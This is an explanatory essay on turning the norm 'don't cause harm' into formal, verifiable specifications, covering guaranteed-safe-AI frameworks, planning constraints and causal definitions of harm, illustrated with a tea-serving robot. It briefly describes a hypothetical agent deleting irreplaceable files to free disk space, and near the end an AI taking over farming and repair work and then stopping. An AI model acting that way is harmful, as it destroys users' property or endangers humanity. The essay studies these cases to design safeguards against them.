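# Turning "don't cause harm" into physical specifications that can be tested

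## The problem and its parts

A norm is a rule in ordinary language about how to behave, and "don't cause harm" is perhaps the most widely shared one. A specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable, and engineers can check a system against it. Turning this norm into a specification is an old problem in robotics, and it has become a central one for researchers who want to prove that AI systems are safe instead of relying on tests alone.

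Suppose a robot carries hot tea to people in a care home, and the manager gives it one instruction, "Don't harm anyone." A human carer could act on that instruction, but an engineer couldn't build the robot from it because it leaves nearly everything unspecified.

The first step is to decide which harms count. A scald and a bruise from a collision do, but a resident might also trip over the robot's base, go thirsty while the robot waits for a clear corridor, or feel humiliated at being served by a machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls harm a vague predicate. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "the liquid touches skin", and it is vague if people disagree about some cases. A splash that reddens the skin for a minute is probably one such case.

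The instruction also doesn't define whom it protects, which could be only the resident who ordered the tea or also a visiting toddler who grabs at cups. It doesn't define what to compare the robot with either. The robot adds a risk of scalding compared with bringing no tea, but it might spill less often than a hurried carer with a tray. A testable specification also needs an acceptable likelihood of harm. Any robot that moves with a hot drink has some chance of spilling it, so a strict "never" would rule out using it to serve tea. The specification needs a time period too, because a scald shows within minutes, while a resident who no longer walks to the kitchen may lose strength over months.

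A physical description of the room doesn't determine what counts as harm or how much of it is acceptable. It would list the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, the mass of the cup, the temperature of the tea, the friction of the floor, and the shapes and movements of the bodies in the chairs. Even a description of every molecule would have no variable for "harm", "resident" or "acceptable". An engineer could use the description to predict that tea at 80 °C will land on the back of a hand, but someone has to specify that this is bad, that it is worse than serving no tea, and how rarely it must happen.

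### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors split the task into three parts, which are a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions would affect the world. The verifier is a procedure that proves, bounds or estimates how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. They don't claim the division is new, and trace it to a problem-solving program from 1961. They call a system with all three parts and a quantitative guarantee "guaranteed safe AI". They say the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They also say the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, allow for too much rather than too little.

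The formal definition starts from a set A of actions, a set O of observations (for the tea robot, sensor readings) and a set S of states of the world. It then has four pieces:

- A policy π : H → Δ(A) is the system's way of acting. H contains every possible history of observations and actions up to the latest observation, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions.
- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. One distribution is enough when the odds are known. A larger set represents Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which nobody can give a single probability, such as whether a confused resident will lunge for the cup.
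- A specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model.
- A verifier V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of values, for instance an interval.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer lies in some permissible set.

For the tea robot, the policy and the world model together produce trajectories, which are the sequences of states the world model passes through over time. Let ψ(π, m) be the probability that no hot tea touches anyone's skin during one delivery. As an example with invented numbers, if the verifier returns the interval from 0.9998 to 1 and the care home accepts any probability above 0.9995, the robot passes. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier that never finishes and keeps improving its estimate. Their formula for this case makes the set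 of values grow over time, which looks like a mistake, since a better estimate should shrink it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so the ceiling of 1 is there to end the pressure to optimise once the system reaches it. Much of the AI literature instead describes good behaviour with a reward function, which a system tries to maximise. If the reward has no upper limit, the system can always gain more by optimising further.

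The definition doesn't tie ψ to harm. A function that returns 1 for every policy has the right mathematical type, and a verifier could instantly confirm that any policy satisfies it. The paper acknowledges that specifying harm is hard, and one of its examples shows this. The specification for a household robot lists cleaning rooms, organising items, bringing items to people and "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The last item only restates the norm in English. Elsewhere, the paper sketches a definition of harm in terms of causes, but calls it just a starting point.

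The other two parts are also hard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction and describes verifiable world models as challenging to construct. But a machine can do much of the proving. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann argues that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and those are what people have to understand and audit.

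### Why rules about outputs fall short

Without a world model, engineers can only write rules about what the robot itself does, such as never moving faster than half a metre per second or never tilting a tray by more than five degrees. They can check these rules against the controller alone. But as Dalrymple and colleagues note, such checks verify only how outputs relate to inputs, when the concern is often how outcomes relate to inputs.

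The same output can have different outcomes depending on the circumstances. Holding out a full cup at chest height is fine in front of a resident with steady hands but dangerous in front of one with a tremor. A hard stop that breaks the rule about tilting may save a child from a collision. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to grasp a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table, which may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dining table. Chatbots have the same problem, because whether their advice harms anyone depends on facts about the reader's life that don't appear in the text of the advice. One could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but testing this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

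Rules about outputs are enough when the output is itself what must be prevented. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Even a speed limit for the tea robot is a good rule if someone has used a model of collisions and bodies to work out why the limit should be half a metre per second rather than two.

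### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the tea robot.

| Level | Kind of specification | For the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers train the robot to deliver tea and leave it at that |
| 1 | Human judges go by intuition and preference | A panel of carers watches deliveries and votes on whether they look safe |
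| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The robot's prompt includes "Don't hand hot drinks to anyone who might drop them" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | "Speed stays below 0.3 m/s whenever an obstacle is within one metre" |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks that supply the human concepts | "Hot liquid never touches a person", where a trained network picks out the persons |
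| 5 | Many small parts that AI writes and humans audit | An AI system drafts definitions of "spill", "scald" and "person"; people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts write out harm in general, covering scalds, falls, thirst and the rest |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The formula also settles whether a diabetic resident gets the sugar she asks for |

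The levels are ranked by how much safety each would give if somebody made it work, which is very uncertain for the highest levels. The ranking also mixes the language of the rule, who wrote it, and how much it covers. Controller designers routinely write level 3 specifications, such as formal rules that keep a drone inside a safe region or a robot arm clear of obstacles, but nobody has written a level 7 specification.

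Level 2 was out of reach until recently. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed building Asimov's laws into robots because "they are in English – how the heck do you ..." Today a developer can put English rules into the prompt of the model that steers the robot. Sermanet and colleagues generated sets of such rules, which they call constitutions, from images and hospital injury reports. They then measured how often a model given these rules agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. The highest agreement rate was 84.3%. For one constitution, automatic amendments raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

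Models are better at understanding a rule in text than at applying it to a scene. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written limits, such as the maximum weight the robot can lift, and asked them to point at objects in a picture that were within those limits. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. On written accident scenarios, the three leading models of the time picked the most likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. Those models are more than a year old, and Google DeepMind (2026) has since released Gemini Robotics 2 and a new safety benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic.

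Level 2 would not provide a guarantee even with better scores. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models that detect a person entering the work area and are designed to stop, but says the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". When a black box interprets a rule written in English, the rule's meaning in practice depends on that interpretation, so a verifier has no exact statement to prove.

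### From the First Law to "dont-disturb"

Isaac Asimov published the First Law of Robotics in 1942, in the short story "Runaround". It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law makes robots obey people and the Third makes them protect themselves, in each case unless this conflicts with a higher law. In the story, a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch material from a pool on Mercury, but the pool is dangerous to it, so it runs in circles around the pool until a man walks into the same danger and the First Law overrides the other two. The plot depends on how the laws rank, and Asimov assumes that Speedy can recognise harm to a man.

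Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, described a hypothetical software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. To prevent such harm, they added two new kinds of constraint to a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal.

The stronger one is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence. Write W₀ for the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ for the description after the j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables of C,

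if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

A dont-disturb constraint requires that wherever a condition C held at the start, it still holds after every step. When the goal is to protect files, C is the condition, applied to each file f, that f is on tape or still exists. The agent must not create new violations, but it doesn't have to fix existing ones. A set of dont-disturb constraints therefore can't contradict itself, because doing nothing satisfies them all.

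The weaker constraint, restore(C), applies only at the end of the plan, and only if the goal doesn't require C to be false. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them should compress them again afterwards. The dont-disturb constraint always takes priority over the user's goal, which always takes priority over restore.

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb constraint. On finding a clash, it has four options:

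- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing that matters.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
- Evade: the planner adds steps that keep the constraint true anyway.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to the goal.

Disavowal fails for the command that deletes paper.tex because the file exists, and confrontation fails because deletion is unconditional. The planner must therefore copy the file to tape first or leave it alone. The comparison takes little computation, with computing time growing with the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

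By 1994, one piece of "don't harm" had an exact meaning and a practical method of enforcement. In the later vocabulary, this is a level 3 specification. ψ equals 1 if the plan respects the dont-disturb constraints and 0 if it doesn't, and the planner's comparison serves as the verifier. Weld and Etzioni greatly simplified the world model by assuming that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects, none of which is true in a care home.

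Weld and Etzioni also left the content of C to whoever writes the constraints. The planner leaves the files alone because a person wrote a constraint about files and tape. For the tea robot, the constraint might be dont-disturb(¬scalded(p)), so that nobody who is unscalded at the start becomes scalded. Someone must still decide what makes "scalded" true and list it among the effects of every action that could cause it. If the description of "put down the cup" omits it, the planner will treat putting the cup down on a resident's lap as safe. Because the constraint compares outcomes with the starting state, it also doesn't protect a resident who already has a scald from getting a second one. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right formalisation. They left open how to limit the use of resources, when an agent should stop people from harming themselves (they guessed users would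 find it "extremely annoying"), and above all how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### The order of the work

Filling in C properly takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Say what harm is. This takes a baseline, the outcome or action with which to compare the actual one (some authors call it the default). Ammann's programme, for example, considers bounds on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. It usually also takes a causal model: a set of variables and equations that says how each variable depends on others and what changes if someone sets one by intervention.
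2. Find proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, as contact pressure does for pain.
3. Build the world model. This may be a modelling stack, meaning several models of the same system at different levels of detail, with stated relations between the levels. The most useful relation is sound abstraction, in which the coarse model allows for everything the finer one can do, so that whatever is provably safe in the coarse model is safe in the finer one.
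4. Ground the words. Grounding ties a human concept, such as "person", to the physical states or sensor readings that count as instances of it.
5. Write the norm as a formula, often in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens.
6. Set the permitted risk.
7. Check that the finished specification means what people intended. Engineers have carried the translation through for robots that touch people and for cars, while other harms have so far resisted it.

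## Defining harm by cause and comparison

Weld and Etzioni's planner protects only the facts someone has listed. An engineer could apply a general definition of harm to any outcome the world model predicts, including outcomes nobody thought to list. Philosophers have proposed many such definitions, and in 2022 two groups of computer scientists turned some of them into formulas.

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. A robot that spills tea on a resident harms her because she would otherwise be unhurt. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, the course of events that didn't happen, so it has to be worked out from a model.

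Some philosophers list states that are bad in themselves, such as pain, disease and death, and call an action harmful if it causes one of them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though being left with the other half is not bad in itself.

### Preemption and failure to benefit

The comparative account gives the wrong answer when a second threat would have caused the same harm if the first had not. In a story by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so on the comparative account the heart attack didn't harm him. Philosophers call this problem preemption.

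The comparative account also counts too much as harm. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him, although most people would say Batman only failed to do him a favour. This problem is serious for machines, because at any moment there are countless things a robot is not doing that would have pleased someone.

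*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Bradley's conclusion that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. A care home could replace it with a list of forbidden injuries, such as scalds, falls and dehydration, but would still have to distinguish those the robot causes from those it fails to prevent. The paper also points out that regulators rely on the word. The proposal for the European Union's AI Act contained more than 25 references to harm.

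### Causing someone to fall below a default

Beckers and colleagues attribute the comparative account's trouble with preemption to its use of but-for causation, in which one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Theorists of causation had already found this idea too narrow because of cases like Batman's. The new definition uses their solution and builds on it in four steps.

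1. Write a causal model. To intervene on one of its variables, replace that variable's equation with a chosen value and recompute everything downstream.
2. Define an actual cause. Suppose that X = x and the outcome o both happened. Then x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if switching X to x′, while holding some set of other variables at the values they actually had, produces o′. If the set is empty, this is but-for causation. (A further condition keeps irrelevant events from counting as part of the cause.)
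3. Gather everything that matters to the person into one outcome variable O, and give each outcome o a utility u(o) between 0 and 1.
4. Choose a default utility d, which is the level of wellbeing that serves as the baseline.

The action X = x then harms the person if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: there is an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

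Strict harm requires a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to, with nothing held fixed.

In the Batman example, let H stand for the heart attack, C for the cannonball's arrival, S for death from the heart attack, K for death from the cannonball, and D for death from either. The equations are S = H, K = (C and not S), and D = (S or K). In the actual events, H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. Switching H to 0 makes K equal to 1, and Batman still dies. But if H is switched to 0 while K is held at its actual value of 0, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is that he lives. If the model had only H, C and D, without separate variables for the two ways of dying, the heart attack wouldn't count as a cause.

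Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on H1. H2 holds, because keeping the clubs caused Robin to go without them. But if the default is that Robin has no clubs, his utility isn't below it and there is no harm. If Batman is instead a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his caddy, a set at the start of every season, the default could reasonably be that Robin gets clubs, and keeping them would then harm him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a diner who considers leaving a tip and keeps the money. The diner harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is to leave one, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

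The causal structure and the utilities can be identical in all these cases, so whether there is harm depends only on the default. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and call this flexibility a feature. The flexibility does reflect how people use the word "harm", but it means that someone must choose the default before an engineer can test for harm.

### The car and the fence

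H3 matters in an example about a self-driving car. Bob's car detects a stationary car that it would hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take control, so the car doesn't alert Bob and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he is injured by hitting the fence, and 0 if he is injured more severely by hitting the other car.

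In the manufacturer's model, the car can either steer into the fence or do nothing. If the default utility is 1, Bob's actual utility of 0.5 is below it, so H1 holds. For H2, we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car didn't hit the stationary one and switch the action to doing nothing. Bob then hits neither the car nor the fence and has utility 1, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him. For H3, we hold nothing fixed. Doing nothing would then have led to the collision and a utility of 0, which is less than 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict. The manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence harmed Bob but was justified.

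Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. We can represent his view by adding a third option, "alert the driver", and assuming that he is right about his driving. That option leads to a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed, so all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him.

The crash is the same in both models, and only the list of options differs. Beckers and colleagues say that their analysis is meant only to locate the source of the disagreement, not to settle it. Still, choosing the options gives the model's writer a lot of power, since an assessor who leaves an option out can't find strict harm in the car's failure to take it. The same applies to the tea robot. If its only options are to hand over the cup or withhold it, a spill during the handover may look like an unavoidable risk of serving tea. If the model also includes setting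 the cup down on a table, that risk looks avoidable.

### Degrees of harm

A yes-or-no definition can't help a designer choose the least harmful of several options. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore measure how far the outcome falls short. When x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, the amount of harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

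and the harm of the action is the largest such amount over all alternatives. Taking the lower of d and u(o′) prevents the formula from blaming people for missing a standard they couldn't reach. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and a diner has only $5 in cash. With utility equal to the tip divided by 100, leaving $5 does no harm, and leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

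Under uncertainty, the simplest extension multiplies the harm in each possible situation by its probability and adds up the results. The choice of default can then change which option is less harmful. Imagine a medicine that keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, and an operation that either cures her completely (utility 1) or kills her (utility 0), where the probability of death, p, is below one half. If the default is full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of p, so the operation is less harmful. If the default is 0.5 because she has grown used to the medicine, the medicine does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medicine is less harmful.

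Beckers and colleagues also let the user replace each probability with a weight, because people don't treat small probabilities consistently. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. They give death a utility of minus one million, so minimising expected harm favours the slower car, yet most people prefer the faster one. Setting the weight of the fatal accident to zero reproduces that preference. This may describe drivers well, but a safety specification that gave fatal accidents no weight would not guard against them. They leave it to policymakers to balance how people judge risks against how they should.

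Adding up harm across people raises the question of who bears it. A policy that harms 1,000 people picked at random seems different from one that harms 1,000 members of a single poor minority. Beckers and colleagues propose naming in advance the groups that need protection, and adding a penalty to the total whenever the average harm in one of them exceeds the population average by a set margin.

### Expected loss against a default action

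Richens and colleagues stay closer to the comparative account. Their baseline is an action, written ā, instead of a level of wellbeing. It could be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following the usual clinical policy. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. For each one, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, counts it as zero if she would have been worse off, and multiplies by the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over the outcomes y gives the expected harm before anyone acts. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected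 utility between the action and the default.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover without help from it. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1.

To compute the harm, Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent traits. Half the patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. With no treatment as the default, a treatment harms a patient if she dies and would have lived without it. Treatment 1 harms no one, because anyone who dies after it is not robust and would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1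 of all patients. It also saves more of the patients who would have died, so its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for Treatment 1. After subtracting expected harm, both treatments have a net benefit of 0.3 over no treatment.

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments. To make it care about the difference, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility,

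V = U − λh,

where λ says how much extra weight harm gets. At λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Penalising harm is different from avoiding risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty, although the trade can only help Alice. It either multiplies the investment or, if the penalty is high enough, cancels it, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant whose default action is to leave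 the investment alone makes the trade when λ, the weight of the harm penalty, is above about 11.9. Below that, it also multiplies by 20. The penalty therefore protects Alice only if someone sets λ high enough, and the definition doesn't specify a value.

### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used other researchers' published statistical model, fitted to data from randomised trials, to predict how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. They defined utility as the improvement in symptoms and the default as a dose of zero, then computed the best dose for λ = 0, 10 and 100.

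The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty for harm and 17.3 mg with a penalty of λ = 100. A dose slightly below the optimum halved expected harm and reduced the average improvement by 0.2%, while a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the improvement by 2%.

No patient took a different dose in this experiment. The numbers also depend on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at another, which researchers can't observe in trials. Utility covered only symptoms, so "harm" here means that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug, and side effects don't count. Even so, the experiment shows that averages can hide a way to reduce harm with little loss of benefit.

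### Why a reward for good outcomes isn't enough

Richens and colleagues prove that any attempt to avoid counterfactuals by giving bad outcomes a lower score, for instance by marking down deaths after Treatment 2, fails in some settings. They call an objective factual if its score depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Expected utility and rewards learned from human feedback are both factual.

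Their theorem covers any factual objective, under one main assumption about the user. It assumes there are three actions, one of them the default, and that the best outcome of each is better for the user than the worst outcome of either of the others. This rules out users who care only about which action the agent takes. Under this assumption, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes a policy that scores best on the objective needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm.

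The proof constructs pairs of environments in which every action leads to the same outcomes equally often, but for different people. The patients who die after a treatment are mostly those who would have died anyway in one environment, and mostly those who would have lived in the other. A factual objective gives the treatment the same score in both, so it ranks the treatment wrongly in one of them.

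The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely. The harm-penalised utility passes the same test for every λ above zero, but only because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the true causal model. The paired environments produce identical statistics, so a harm-averse agent couldn't use outcome data to tell them apart either. It would need to know something about the mechanism, such as what the allergy does.

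### Where the two definitions disagree

| | Default utility (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern) | Default action (Richens, Beard and Thompson) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A level of wellbeing | An action or policy |
| Alternatives compared | Every action in the model | The default action only |
| Idea of cause | Actual causation, with other variables held fixed where needed | But-for causation, with the option of following only some causal paths |
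| Patients harmed by Treatment 1 | 16% | 0% |
| Patients harmed by Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% |

The percentages for the default utility come from Beckers and colleagues, who take a cure as the default and compare all the options at once. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have survived with Treatment 2, who make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, because this is another case of preemption.

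They object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a rule of minimising harm would favour this over Treatment 2. By their own method, withholding treatment would harm 46% of patients. The objection has less force against the harm-penalised utility, which also counts benefits. Under that utility, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so no treatment scores higher only if λ exceeds 3.

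Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition can count a harmless choice as a harm. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. If his officer tries to rescue him, the first sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if the officer doesn't, the second will. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter fires. The soldier would have died either way, so it seems wrong to say that the officer harmed him. But the rival definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. With that fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition counts the officer's choice as a cause of death and a harm.

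To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues count only some of the paths by which an action affects the outcome. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, one can ignore Alice's effect on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to choose the paths, so a modeller can pick the ones that give the desired result. Richens and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the question being asked, and they support this with two stories. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob dead to spare him death by torture. The causal models are equivalent, yet people tend to see harm in the first case and not in the second. If that intuition is right, no single formula applied to the causal model alone can match ordinary judgement.

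### Choosing the baseline

Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose image-reading system is more accurate overall than its doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, and she dies. Her family compares her death with what would have happened with a human reader, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy, which was to use the system. Neither side claims to derive its baseline from the physical facts. They can agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about whether she was harmed.

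Suppose that a carer scalds a resident in 3 of every 10,000 tea deliveries and the tea robot does so in 2 (both numbers are invented), and that the two kinds of accident are unrelated. If each scald counts as one unit of harm and everything else is ignored, the robot's expected harm compared with bringing no tea is 2 in 10,000. Compared with the carer, its expected harm is still almost exactly 2 in 10,000, because the robot hardly ever scalds a resident whom the carer would also have scalded, and its expected benefit is about 3 in 10,000. With a harm penalty, the robot therefore scores higher than the carer only if λ is below about 0.5, even though it causes a third fewer scalds. The harm from thirst depends even more on the baseline. A resident who waits an hour for her tea is no worse off than with no tea, but much worse off than with a punctual carer.

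*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate of an action as the share of individuals who do worse under it than they would under an alternative that is worse on average. The rate can be high when the effects of the two actions vary widely from person to person.

Comparing options two at a time brings a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and yet C is more harmful than A. A simple invented case shows how this can happen. Three types of patient are equally common, and their outcomes, on a scale where 3 is best, are:

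| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Treatment C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose two thirds of patients do better on treatment B than on A, two thirds do better on C than on B, and two thirds do better on A than on C. A doctor who always switched to the less harmful treatment would move from A to B to C and back to A. Using the same default action for all comparisons prevents this, because each treatment then gets a single number, but the ranking may depend on which default is used.

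Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should drop counterfactual comparisons and rank treatments by expected utility. Their proposal is part of a wider dispute in medicine, which Beckers and colleagues review. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who die after treatment but would have recovered without it. Expected utility guarantees a consistent ranking, but it can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2 unless the utility function assigns different values to the two kinds of death.

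### What an engineer would need to know

Both definitions require a causal model, not just a record of what happened. A perfect trial would show that 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with either treatment, but not whether the patients who died on a treatment would have lived without it, since no patient can be in both groups. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. The share of patients harmed can't exceed either the share who would recover untreated or the share who die when treated, so the bound for both treatments is 0.2, the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2. Using this bound in place of the true harm keeps an agent cautious, but it gives both treatments the same value, and the difference between them was what motivated the definition.

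Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply similar reasoning to the harm that an AI system expects to cause. They assume that the system acts as if guided by a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. An observer who sees only decisions and results can then work out a range for the expected harm in that model, but usually not its exact value. Their printed formula seems to contain an error, because it would put the harm of both treatments at 0.3 or more. If good and bad outcomes are swapped to correct this, the range for each treatment is 0 to 0.2. Watching a medical AI prescribe Treatment 2 would therefore not reveal whether its model includes patients killed by the drug who would otherwise have lived. Bellot and colleagues report similar limits for some rival definitions of harm.

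The definition that uses actual causation is also hard to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. In the worst case, the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect this to matter little in practice, because most disputes about harm involve a handful of variables with a few values each, and a computer can check every combination. Large policy questions often involve many similar people, which should also simplify the search, and but-for causation is much easier to check. Richens and colleagues are less confident, and note that even their simple dose model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. A world model of the tea robot would also have continuous positions, speeds and temperatures, so an engineer would have to reduce it to a few coarse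 events before checking what caused a scald.

Finally, both definitions take the utility function as given. Richens and colleagues could use a symptom score psychiatrists had already developed, and the example about Bob gave numbers for his injuries. For the tea robot, somebody would have to put a number on, for instance, how much worse a blister is than a red patch.

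## Physical stand-ins for harm

Some researchers avoid putting numbers on injuries by looking for a stand-in, a property that can be stated with fewer ethical judgments and that rules out the worst outcomes whenever it holds. Dalrymple gives the example of a technician who knows nothing about music but can keep an audience's ears safe by holding the sound below 80 decibels. The limit won't make the concert good, and it rules out some loud passages that would have hurt nobody, but anyone with a sound meter can check whether it is met.

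### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, stated the general idea in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). According to the hypothesis, the finite trajectories of a suitable world model have a set of features such that:

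- each feature takes values in (−∞, 0], so it can reach 0 but never exceed it;
- people can understand the features;
- if all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable;
- it is feasible, with high probability and with technologies within the reach of science, to bring them all to 0.

Existential safety means roughly that humanity survives and keeps its future. The hypothesis is about catastrophes, but an engineer can use the same approach for smaller harms such as scalds. For the tea robot, one feature could be the negative of the area of skin that hot liquid touches during a delivery. This feature reaches its maximum of 0 when no hot liquid touches anyone.

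The hypothesis claims only that some such set exists, so a counterexample to one set doesn't refute it. The hypothesis would be false if every set that people can understand either leaves room for a catastrophe or is too strict to achieve. A ban on violence leaves room for a catastrophe because an AI system could take over all farming and repair work, wait until nobody else knew how to do it, and then stop. A ban on any influence on people would be too strict, since any useful system influences someone.

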